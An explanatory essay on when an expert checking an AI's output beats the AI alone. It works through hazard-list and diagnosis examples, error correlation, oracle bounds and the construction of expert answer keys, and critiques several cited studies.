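# Human-AI complementarity in expert judgement: when expert checking improves on AI alone

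## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. Researchers study it in work where mistakes have serious consequences and experts are scarce, such as diagnosing patients, reading scans, listing the ways a machine can injure its operator, and looking for security holes in software. AI systems now find much of what matters in such work, but they also miss problems that specialists find. This does not directly imply that the best result needs a specialist as well, although many people conclude that it does. A small invented example shows the missing step in their reasoning.

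### Three claims

A machine has 20 known hazards. An AI system lists 14 of them, and a safety engineer, working separately, lists 15. Merging the two lists gives 18 hazards, so 11 are on both lists, 3 are only on the AI's, 4 are only on the engineer's, and 2 are on neither.

These numbers fit three different claims:

- The AI misses problems that experts find (four of them here).
- An expert with AI beats an expert alone (18 against 15).
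- An expert with AI beats AI alone (18 against 14).

All three claims hold in this example, but they don't always hold together. Suppose a second machine also has 20 hazards, and a stronger AI lists 17 of them. The engineer alone would list 12, including two that the AI missed. This time she corrects the AI's list instead of working separately. She adds one of those two hazards, overlooks the other, and deletes three real ones that seem far-fetched to her, which leaves 17 + 1 − 3 = 15. The AI still misses hazards that the expert finds, and the expert still does better with the AI than without it, 15 against 12. But her checking made the list worse, because the AI alone had found 17.

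On a third machine, the engineer does worse with the AI's list than without it. The AI finds 10 hazards and she finds 18 alone, but the list distracts her and she finishes with 16.

| Machine (20 hazards each) | AI alone | Expert alone | Expert with AI | Most hazards found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 15 | 18 | both together |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 15 | AI alone |
| Third | 10 | 18 | 16 | expert alone |

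In every row, the AI misses problems that the expert finds, but a different option performs best in each row. Only the comparison with AI alone shows whether the expert's checking improves the result. The AI's misses mean that a checker has something to add, but she may fail to add it, or may remove more real problems than she adds.

The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "broken leg" for cases where a person can correct a formula. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg can predict better. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define the condition for such cases as a probability above zero that the human is right where the algorithm is wrong. That condition is easy to meet. Their condition for "synergy", or complementarity, is much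 stricter, because the final decision must be right more often than both the AI's and the human's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a reason why the stricter condition can fail even when the person and the model are both good. If they rely on the same literature and conventional assumptions, their judgements may be correlated, so the second opinion adds little new information.

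Real data show the difference between the claims as clearly as the invented machines do. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed two studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma, in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. They also had the model's prediction for each case. They scored each stated probability *p* as 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the patient had the condition and 0 if not, so higher is better. Across 8,723 readings in six settings, clinicians with AI always scored higher on average than clinicians alone and lower than the model alone. In the melanoma study, AI support raised the clinicians' average by 0.084 but left it 0.021 below the model's. (Some clinicians saw the same case more than once, so one reading may have influenced another.) Khosravi and Huo compared these results with a coding benchmark on which an AI agent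 alone passed 0.67% of the time, humans alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. The benchmark was designed for collaboration, so it shows that complementarity can happen, but not that it is common. AI helped the humans in both the clinical studies and the coding benchmark, but a comparison with humans alone would miss that the model alone did best in the clinical studies and passed almost nothing on the benchmark.

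*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls an improvement on the human alone "human augmentation" and says it can be the right thing to measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. For example, a hospital that must have a doctor sign every report wants to know whether the doctor does better with AI. This comparison doesn't show whether the doctor makes the report more accurate than it would be with AI alone.

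### The "fundamental theorem"

The expectation that a person and a computer together do best is older than today's AI. In medicine, it is known as the "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics, the field that studies information and computing in health care. Charles Friedman published the theorem in 2009. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, states it in the form many people would now recognise, that human and computer combined will outperform either alone. The article then cites studies of complex medical reasoning in which AI alone beat people who had access to the same AI, and concludes that they contradict the theorem.

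They contradict that version of the claim, but Friedman's own wording is more modest. *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026) reports that he claimed only that people do "better" with an information resource than without it. He made the same comparison in 2013, when he wrote that people with information technology will be "better than the same persons performing the same task unassisted" (quoted in Maojo and Kulikowski, 2013, *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'*). Neither statement compares assisted people with a computer working alone. An AI that outscores assisted doctors therefore does not contradict Friedman, and nobody can cite him as proof that a good AI needs a doctor.

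It is also not a theorem. Maojo and Kulikowski called it an intuitive hypothesis that nobody can deduce, demonstrate or falsify. Saying that nobody can falsify it seems too strong, since their letter also describes the theorem as open to refutation in practice. Once the person, the task and the tool are specified, the claim becomes a prediction that an experiment can test. Their more useful objection is that computers sometimes make work worse, for instance when an organisation introduces them with a poor model of its own work.

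Payne and colleagues propose a stronger version of the theorem, in which a health system that keeps learning, and keeps optimising how people and AI collaborate, will outperform humans or AI alone. This version does claim complementarity, but it comes from a viewpoint article with no data. It also depends heavily on the condition about optimising, since a defender could blame any failure on too little optimisation.

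### Scoring against an answer key

Testing any of these comparisons requires an answer key, which is a list of the problems or correct answers in a case, fixed independently of the AI output it will score. The 20 hazards are an example. Experts usually have to write the answer key, and they can leave things out.

Checking a reviewer's list against a key gives two numbers, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the problems in the key that the reviewer finds. On the first machine, it is 70% for the AI, 75% for the engineer and 90% for the merged list. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reported problems that are real. Suppose the AI reported 25 hazards, of which 14 were real, and the engineer reported 18, of which 15 were real. Their precision is then 56% and 83%. If they share no false alarms and nobody filters the merged list, it has 32 entries, 18 of them real, so its precision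 is 56%, about the same as the AI's.

Merging two reviewers' lists of hazards can never lower recall, because the merged list keeps every hazard that either reviewer found. Two reviewers who work separately will therefore almost always find more together than either found alone, and the same would probably be true of two different AI systems.

Complementarity needs a measure that counts both sorts of mistake. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the standard definition:

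*L*(team) < min{ *L*(human), *L*(AI) }

Here *L* is the error, or "loss", over the same set of cases. The team's error has to be strictly below the lower of the two separate errors. For a list of hazards, someone has to decide what a false alarm costs relative to a miss. Let a miss cost 1 and a false alarm cost *w*. The losses on the first machine are then:

- AI alone: 6 + 11*w*
- engineer alone: 5 + 3*w*
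- merged list: 2 + 14*w*

The merged list beats the AI's list whenever *w* is below 4/3, but it beats the engineer's only when *w* is below 3/11, or about 0.27. The same lists therefore show complementarity in a chemical plant, where a miss may kill someone and a false alarm wastes an hour, but not for a team that already has more false reports than it can read.

Ferrario and colleagues list several limits of the definition. It is relative, so two poor judges can satisfy it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. No team can satisfy it if the AI is already perfect. Applying it requires the true answers, so it can be used to assess past cases but not to decide whose judgement to trust about a current patient. An average over many cases can hide a group of patients for whom the team does worse. The definition also leaves out the size of the gain and the cost of the expert's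 time, which a manager would presumably ask about first.

### Finding problems and choosing answers

Hazard analysis and security testing both involve finding problems. The answer is a list, so the expert's findings can be added to the AI's. Other expert work requires a single answer, such as whether a mole is malignant or which disease best explains the symptoms. When the expert and the AI disagree on such a question, someone has to choose between their answers.

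When a task has a single right answer, cases can be sorted by who got them right. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) sorts its cases into those where doctor and AI are both right, only the doctor is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong. The share where only the doctor is right is what a human could add, and the share where only the AI is right is what could be lost by letting the human decide. A hypothetical perfect selector, or oracle, would get every case that either of them gets right. Real people do not select perfectly, and Campagner and colleagues tabulate the ways a final decision can go wrong. Two of these matter most for a checker. One is dropping one's own right answer for the AI's wrong one, which they link to automation bias, and the other is overriding an AI that was right. The engineer made the second mistake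 when she deleted three real hazards.

Most experiments test how people choose from a fixed set of options. In the collection of Vaccaro and colleagues, about 85% of the effect sizes (measured differences between two ways of working) come from such tasks, and only about 10% from tasks with open-ended responses. Checking a list of hazards has elements of both. The expert decides whether to keep each entry, which resembles the tasks in most of these experiments, but she also has to think of hazards missing from the list, which mostly doesn't resemble them. The evidence therefore bears more directly on wrongly deleted items than on missing ones.

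### Who looks first

In AI-first review, the expert sees the AI's output before judging. In independent review, the expert and the AI judge separately, and someone merges their findings afterwards. The engineer used independent review on the first machine and AI-first review on the second.

AI-first review takes less work because the expert starts from a draft, but it exposes her to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or overlook what it leaves out. Independent review protects her judgement, but it requires a full expert analysis and a rule for settling disagreements.

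Many workflows fall in between, with the expert answering first, then seeing the AI's view and possibly revising. The final answer is still not independent of the AI. In the diagnosis study just mentioned, five specialists worked in this order, and their final diagnoses converged strongly with the AI's. The expert's answer can also influence the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers. The model was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, against 3% when it had not. The check was small, and the researchers thought of it only after reading the transcripts, but the difference is unlikely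 to be due to chance. A language model will probably give a more independent second opinion if the prompt leaves out the first. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two orders, at 85% with the AI first and 82% with the doctor first.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Theory can show which patterns of error make complementarity possible and which rule it out, but not how often these patterns occur. Answer-key studies score experts and AI against the same list, which shows what each finds. They don't show what an expert would add to the AI's output or delete from it unless she actually works with that output. Controlled experiments can test all three claims if they also measure the AI alone.

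*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) noted that AI explanations had improved teams only in settings where the AI alone did better than both the human and the best team. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, can show whether a result holds across tasks and systems, but they can compare teams with the AI alone only where the original experiments measured the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Only 171 of those effect sizes, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI alone.

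Studying AI systems in use shows what professionals do with them over months and years, which a one-hour experiment can't show. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flagged clots at first and 12% by the second year. We can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether they had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped looking as hard.

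## When combining two judges can beat the better one

Counting the cases that only the expert gets right and those that only the AI gets right shows how much combining the two could help.

### Opportunity and risk

Suppose that a dermatologist and an AI separately classify the same 100 moles as malignant or benign, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right | 62 | 8 | 70 |
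| Dermatologist wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of cases where only the human is right the *opportunity*, and the share where only the AI is right the *risk*. Here the opportunity is 8% and the risk is 18%. The oracle, which picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, fails only on the 12 moles that both get wrong. Its accuracy is therefore:

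oracle = AI accuracy + opportunity = human accuracy + risk

This gives 80 + 8 = 70 + 18 = 88%. The AI falls short of the oracle by the opportunity, and the dermatologist falls short of it by the risk, so the better of the two falls short by whichever is smaller:

oracle's gain over the better judge = min(opportunity, risk)

The gain is 8 points here. If either number were zero, choosing between the two answers could never beat the better judge.

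The dermatologist and the AI disagree about 26 moles, and she doesn't know which 8 of them she has right. If she always trusts herself, she gets 70% right, and if she tosses a coin over each disagreement, she can expect to get 75% right. To beat the AI, she has to overrule it correctly more often than wrongly. She has 18 chances to overrule it wrongly and 8 to overrule it correctly, so she must be more than 18/8 = 2.25 times as likely to overrule it when she is right as when she is wrong.

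A better AI is harder to improve on. If it gets 90 moles right and the dermatologist alone is right about only 3, the risk rises to 23%, and she has to be almost eight times as likely to overrule the AI when she is right as when she is wrong.

### Why a weaker judge can help

The dermatologist is less accurate than the AI but still raises the ceiling by 8 points. A more accurate colleague might raise it by less. Suppose the colleague gets 78 moles right, but the AI also gets 77 of those right, perhaps because both learned from the same textbook images. She is then right about only one mole that the AI gets wrong, so an oracle choosing between her and the AI would reach only 81%.

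Error correlation measures this difference. It is 0 when two judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they make mistakes on exactly the same cases. In these examples it is 0.33 for the dermatologist and the AI, and 0.88 for the colleague and the AI. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the two judges' error rates and φ their error correlation. The oracle's accuracy is then:

1 − *e*₁*e*₂ − φ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

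If the dermatologist's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the oracle would reach 94% accuracy. Its accuracy falls as the correlation between their mistakes rises. At a correlation of 0.76, the dermatologist shares every one of the AI's mistakes, so the oracle is only as accurate as the AI, at 80%.

### People and models looking at fake photographs

Courts and insurers now have to tell real photographs of things like damaged goods and dented cars from AI-generated ones. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) measured error correlation on this task in *Can You Trust What You See?*. They collected 200 real photographs and used six image generators to make a fake version of each, for a total of 1,200 fakes. They showed 20 images to each of 136 people without forensic training, and all 1,400 to four AI models.

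The models were right and wrong on much the same images, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.84, compared with only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. Adding more models was therefore a poor substitute for adding a person. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, about four times the share expected if their errors had been unrelated. Shi and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference in judgements by 416 people on tasks related to AI safety, where errors correlated at 0.60 between two models and at 0.41 between people and models.

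Tan and colleagues also report three of the four cells of a two-by-two table. People corrected a wrong majority of the models on 18.8% of images, the models corrected a wrong majority of people on 10.4%, and both were wrong on 15.2%. If both were right on the rest, people scored about 74%, the models 66% and the oracle 85%, a possible gain of about 10 points over people alone. These totals are approximate, since Tan and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties, and a "majority" of people was often only one or two people.

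Much of this opportunity arises because the models call an image real unless the evidence against it is strong. They never called a real photograph fake, but they missed more than half of the fakes. Tan and colleagues turned each model's verdict and stated confidence into a score for how fake the image looked. By that score, three of the four models ranked fakes above real photographs more reliably than people did (75% to 81% of the time, against 69%). So lowering the models' threshold for calling an image fake might also provide some of the improvement that people added.

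That is probably not true of all of it, though. One fake showed burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, but one participant rejected it on the grounds that nobody would serve burnt toast with good tomatoes.

The result also depends on the mix of images. Most of the images in the test were fake, which lowers the accuracy of models that tend to answer "real". If 90% of the photographs an insurer received were real and 10% were fake, an average model would be right about 94% of the time and people about 64%, at the rates Tan and colleagues measured. The opportunity could be at most 5.6%, because the model errs only on fakes, while the risk would be over 30%, because people reject more than a third of real photographs. The people and models that looked like good partners in the experiment would make a poor team at this insurer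 unless the people were very selective about when they overruled the models.

### Conditions and limits

Mark Steyvers and colleagues modelled how to combine human and machine judgements in *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (2022). In their model, the combination can beat both judges only if the correlation between the judges' errors is low enough, but a low correlation doesn't guarantee it. Researchers tried to identify the other conditions in several 2026 papers.

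Campagner and colleagues start from the disagreements. They assume that when human and AI agree, the final decision is the answer they share. The final decisions then beat both judges if and only if two things hold:

- When the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the human is right more often than not.
- When it sides with the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than not.

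If the AI is the more accurate judge, meeting the first condition also meets the second. As in the dermatologist's case, the expert has to overrule the AI correctly more often than wrongly.

They checked these conditions on seven clinical datasets. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice (simulated in five of the seven), and then made a final decision. The final decisions were more accurate than both the AI and the unaided clinicians in the three datasets where the unaided clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, and the final decisions were less accurate than the AI.

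In the four failures, clinicians erred more by rejecting the AI's right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. They kept a wrong answer when the AI was right in 1,339 readings, and gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong in 169. Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest that clinicians weren't deferring too much. In the study of knee scans, radiologists were right and the AI wrong in 223 of 1,548 readings, and they kept their right answer in 202 of them. The AI was right and the radiologists wrong in another 284, and they accepted its correction in only 46. Their final accuracy was 77%, against 80% for the AI alone and about 95% for an oracle that always picked the right answer when either had it. Clinicians in these studies had committed to an answer before seeing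 the AI's, which may have made them harder to persuade. Reviews in which clinicians see the AI's answer first could easily produce the opposite mistake, with clinicians accepting its wrong answers.

Other results show when combining judges can't help. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, summarises a 2022 result by Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi. They divide cases into kinds and assume that on each kind the combination's error rate lies between the two judges' error rates. Under that assumption, the combination can't beat the better judge if one judge is at least as good on every kind of case, or if neither judge's error rate varies from one kind to another. So a dermatologist must be better than the AI on some kind of mole, even if she is sometimes right where the AI is wrong. Campagner and colleagues describe a related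 "no free lunch" theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), which shows that a rule based only on each judge's overall accuracy generally can't achieve complementarity.

Ferrario's own theorems concern whether a team can beat the oracle, which is harder than beating the better judge. A team that only chooses between the two judges' answers can't. On yes-or-no questions, a team that blends the judges' probabilities can't either, under the usual scoring methods, as long as the blend stays between the two. A team can beat the oracle when estimating a quantity. If the true load on a beam is 10 tonnes, an engineer who says 8 and an AI that says 12 are both wrong, but their average is right.

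People can also exceed the oracle by thinking again. In one of Campagner and colleagues' datasets, endoscopists reached the right answer in 245 of 10,580 readings where both they and the AI were wrong at first.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim a sharper limit. Above a certain error correlation, they argue, no rule that combines two judges' answers and levels of confidence can beat the better judge. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, they put the limit at a correlation of 0.8. Their numbers don't hold up well:

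- At 80% accuracy, their formula for the limit gives 3.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. They do note that the formula is exact only for judges who are barely better than chance, but they use it for much better ones.
- Another of their formulas gives a team accuracy of about 98% for two such judges with unrelated errors. Both judges would be wrong on 4% of cases, so even the oracle would only reach 96%.
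- Their model treats each judge's evidence as a noisy measurement with bell-shaped errors. If two judges have equally good evidence of this kind, averaging it beats either judge at any correlation below 1. The gain just becomes very small. With a correlation of 0.9 between their evidence, two 80% judges would reach about 80.6%.

Guo and colleagues' data fit a gradual decline in the gain from combining judges, as the correlation between their errors rises, at least as well as they fit a hard limit. Among 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier, those below the limit gained 4.2% on average, and those above it gained 0.3%, which is not distinguishable from zero. Correlated errors clearly reduce the gain, but an error correlation above the limit is not a good reason to rule out a team.

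### When people ignore the overlap

Two judges can also make mistakes together because they rely on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what happens when the person doesn't allow for this.

One of their examples is a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from just one of them means only a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people so outnumber sick ones that most flags are mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, flags from both mean an 83% chance. Two flags might therefore justify a treatment that one could not. A two-by-two table of their separate decisions doesn't show this benefit.

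Now suppose the AI reads the same scan as the doctor and makes exactly the same mistakes. Its flag adds no information, so the chance of disease stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will believe it is 83%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues model a person and an AI who each see some of the available clues about an unknown quantity. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The *strength* of a judge's information is one divided by the variance of its error, and it grows with the number of clues. Let *p* be the strength of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* the strength of the person's information and *a* the strength of the AI's, with *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*. The expected squared errors are:

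- person alone: 1/(*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1/(*p* + *a*)
- person with AI, ignoring the overlap: 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

The last term is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero. If *p* and *h* are both 1, the formulas give these results:

| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | *a* below 1.55 | *a* above 1.55 |
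| 67% | *a* below 0.68 | *a* from 0.68 to 1.10 | *a* above 1.10 |
| 85% | *a* below 1 | never | *a* above 1 |

Even a weak AI helps a person who already has less than half of its information, but if she has more than half, a weak AI makes her judgement worse because she counts the shared evidence twice. Complementarity becomes impossible once the overlap exceeds 1/2 + *h*/(2(*p* + *h*)), which is 75% here. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse for having seen the AI's answer, and she would beat the AI whenever she knew something it didn't.

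Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, AI alone will eventually outperform the two combined. That depends on whether the AI can get enough information. With an overlap of 10%, the AI would need to be 5.7 times as strong as the person before it did better alone. An AI that sees a patient's records but can't examine the patient might never become that strong. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real jobs to future work, so we can't yet say which row of the table describes radiology or hazard analysis.

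### The "competence shadow"

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) applies similar ideas to hazard analysis, where the answer is a list. The title refers to how an AI's list may narrow the range of hazards an engineer thinks of. In Siddique's main example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and an AI finds 65%.

In AI-first review, four factors reduce the engineer's ability to find what the AI missed:

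- The AI's list frames the problem, so she considers only 80% of the possible hazards.
- Checking the list takes up most of her effort, which leaves 30% for finding new hazards.
- She keeps only 70% of the hazards that she finds and the AI didn't list.
- Her managers see how fast the AI is and give her 60% of the usual time.

Multiplying these leaves her with 10% of her normal ability, so she finds 8.6% of the hazards that the AI missed instead of her usual 85%.

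Writing *h* for the engineer's recall and *a* for the AI's, Siddique compares four ways of working:

| Way of working | Formula for recall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.10 × *h* | 0.68 |
| Independent, three engineers and AI | 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × (1 − *h*)³(1 − *a*) | 0.88 |
| Human-first | *h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.7 × 0.7 × *a* | 0.90 |
| AI for paperwork only | *h* × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) | 0.84 |

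In the formula for independent review, 0.12 is the share of hazards lost to blind spots everyone shares (a correlation of 0.3 times a blind-spot probability of 0.4). In human-first review, the engineer finishes her own list before the AI looks for gaps. One 0.7 in its formula accounts for her list limiting the AI's search, and the other for her accepting only 70% of its suggestions. When the AI does only paperwork, such as formatting and filling in templates, the engineer does all the safety analysis herself. Siddique allows a 3% chance that the paperwork includes some real analysis, in which case she would miss half of the hazards she would otherwise find.

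Siddique assumed all of these values and says that nobody has measured them in safety work. Some of the conclusions don't depend much on the exact values. For instance, AI-first review does worse than the engineer alone whenever she keeps less than about two thirds of her normal ability, and the example assumes she keeps only 10%. But several of the comparisons have problems.

AI-first review scores 0.68, which is worse than the engineer alone (0.85) but better than the AI alone (0.65). It can't score below the AI because the formula assumes that the engineer never deletes a real hazard, so we can't use the model to test whether her checking might make the AI's list worse. Siddique puts the recall an AI needs for AI-first review to match the engineer alone at 0.74, but the formula gives 0.84, so the AI would have to be almost as good as she is.

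The 0.88 for independent review is for three engineers and an AI, while the baseline of 0.85 is for one engineer. For one engineer and the AI, the same formula gives 0.84, which is below the baseline. That is impossible, because merging two lists can't lose hazards that the engineer found alone. The error arises because Siddique subtracts the common blind spots from the team's score but not from the baseline. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the extra engineers, since the formula gives 0.78 for one engineer, 0.878 for three, and 0.879 for three with the AI.

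The error-correlation formula from earlier in this section gives a more consistent estimate for one engineer and the AI. Together they would find 95% of the hazards if their misses were unrelated, 90% at an error correlation of 0.3, and no more than the engineer's 85% at 0.57. Independent review with one engineer could therefore be considerably better than Siddique's formula suggests, although it would also include false alarms from both, which this estimate leaves out.

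The human-first result of 0.90 depends on giving the engineer enough time. Siddique writes that time pressure also affects the first stage of human-first review, but leaves this effect out of the formula. If managers also cut the engineer's time to 60% in human-first review, the result drops to 0.67, slightly below AI-first review. So the large advantage of human-first review in this example depends on managers cutting her time only when the AI goes first.

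Human-first review is designed to protect the engineer's judgement from a mediocre AI, but it could lose some of a very good AI's findings. With Siddique's other values unchanged, it does worse than the AI alone once the AI's recall passes about 92%. If the AI could find 95% of the hazards on its own, the final list would contain 92% of them, because the AI would search less freely after seeing the engineer's list and she would reject some of its correct suggestions.

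### Complementarity as a record of past cases

Complementarity can be measured only on past cases, and it's a yes-or-no property that doesn't reflect the size or cost of the gain. Ferrario and colleagues therefore conclude that it shouldn't be the main goal of human-AI work, though they still think it's useful as evidence.

Their argument builds on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A patient can't check a diagnosis that a doctor and an AI reach together, but she can have good reason to accept it if their way of working is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes a record of the two doing better together than either did alone, tests on the right kind of patients, the doctor's training, and monitoring after software updates. Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability, since a doctor could simply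 defer to a perfect AI. Nor is it sufficient, since two poor judges could do better together and still be unreliable.

To take account of costs, they subtract them from the gain:

net gain = (loss of the better judge − loss of the team) − *v* × cost

Here *v* is the smallest improvement an institution would accept for one unit of cost. Suppose the dermatologist spends five minutes on each of the 100 moles and raises accuracy from 80% to 82%. The two extra correct diagnoses take 500 minutes, or just over four hours each. A hospital might well spend that long to catch a melanoma the AI missed, but not to clear a harmless mole the AI called malignant, when a cheap follow-up test would have cleared it anyway.

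Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic laboratory that compares voices on recordings. The examiner and the software nearly always agree under the conditions for which the laboratory has tested the software. Further rounds of comparison would improve accuracy slightly, but the examiner has to document each one well enough to withstand cross-examination, and the extra time delays investigations and trials. They conclude that the laboratory can be highly reliable without pursuing those gains.

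This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that complementarity is backward-looking, since all evidence about reliability comes from past cases. It works less well when the AI changes often. A team's record with last year's model is weak evidence of how it will perform with a new one, particularly if the new model no longer makes the mistakes the expert used to catch. Ferrario and colleagues accept that updates weaken the evidence and call for retesting.

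Their reply also shifts the question from accuracy to trust. A patient may have good reason to trust a doctor and an AI working together even if the AI alone would be more accurate. Training, monitoring and careful documentation can support that trust without showing that the doctor improves the diagnosis.

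## How an expert answer key is built and scored

To test whether an expert improves an AI's work, researchers score the work against an answer key before and after she checks it. Someone first has to establish that each entry in the key is real, and then decide which of a reviewer's findings match those entries. A mistake at either step can change which reviewer appears best.

### Four kinds of key

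| Kind of key | Why an entry counts as true | How the key goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed outcomes | A later test or event confirmed it | It lacks problems that nobody tested for or reported |
| Planted flaws | Someone put the flaw there on purpose | Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones |
| Panel consensus | Experts agreed on it | The experts may share a blind spot |
| Pooled findings | A reviewer found it and someone verified it | It lacks problems that every reviewer missed |

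An answer key based on confirmed outcomes depends least on anyone's opinion. A tissue sample (biopsy) shows whether a lump was cancer, whatever the radiologist or the AI concluded from the scan. But patients usually have a biopsy only because someone suspected cancer, so a patient whose cancer nobody suspected may be recorded as healthy. Confirmation also takes time. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, ran an AI on old mammograms (breast X-rays) of women who had later developed cancer in their other breast. The AI detected 271 of the cancers and also marked 81 of those on earlier mammograms, a median of 13 months before diagnosis. Anyone scoring the AI on the day of those earlier mammograms would have counted the 81 marks as false alarms.

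For lists of hazards, accident reports are the closest thing to a correct answer key. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, used such reports to check the work of two hospital teams. Each team had mapped how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, and had listed the ways each step could fail. Over three years, staff had reported 22 relevant incidents, and nine were of types that the teams hadn't listed. Seven of those nine were missed doses. Incident reports can show what experts overlooked, but they can't show that a listed hazard is imaginary, because it may not have happened yet. They are also very incomplete. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the harmful events found by a systematic review of patient records.

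Researchers who plant flaws know exactly what is wrong and where, but the flaws may not resemble real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models to review chip designs written as code. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Other AI models had made the real bugs while writing the designs. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI systems that review research papers also did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

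The difficulty of planted flaws also depends on who makes them and how. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, calls a first set of planted errors "a bust" because AI models found them too easily. Making them harder meant deleting important text from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. In *FLAWS* (2025), errors planted by GPT-5 were generally harder to find than those planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A recall of 80% on planted flaws therefore doesn't mean a reviewer would find 80% of natural ones.

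An answer key based on planted flaws can still be wrong. In six of Mahmud's initial 120 designs, the "buggy" version worked correctly and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six designs accounted for half of the bugs that the models seemed to miss. The material around the planted flaws can also have problems. Litvak couldn't measure precision because nobody had checked the original papers for existing problems.

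A panel of experts can write the answer key when there are no outcomes to wait for and planting errors is impractical. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a British radiotherapy centre where a facilitator listed 34 ways that lung treatment could go wrong. Staff separately scored each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detectability. For half of the 34, their scores on at least one scale differed by more than five points. They then met, agreed on final scores, removed two entries and added four. Someone who used the final list as a key would see only the agreed scores, not the earlier disagreement.

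The result also depends on who is on the panel. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface-guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, physicists and therapists gave significantly different detectability scores to 44% of the possible failures. A panel can also agree on a list with a large gap. The two hospital teams included people from several professions but still left out missed doses, the failure staff reported most often.

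A pooled key combines the findings of all the reviewers, human and AI, after someone has verified each finding. *PRISM* (2026) uses this method for flaws in research papers. A pooled key can include problems that no single expert would have listed. But it omits any problem that every reviewer missed, so it overstates everyone's recall. It also isn't independent of the AI, because some of its entries are the AI's own findings. A newer AI scored against the same pool would get no credit for finding real problems that the earlier reviewers all missed.

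### Keys that favour like-minded experts

Asking one good expert to write the key is simplest, but good experts find different things. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators analyse the same videos of people trying out a product. Between them they found 93 problems, of which only 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. *The evaluator effect* (2003) reviews eleven studies of this kind, in which the average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%.

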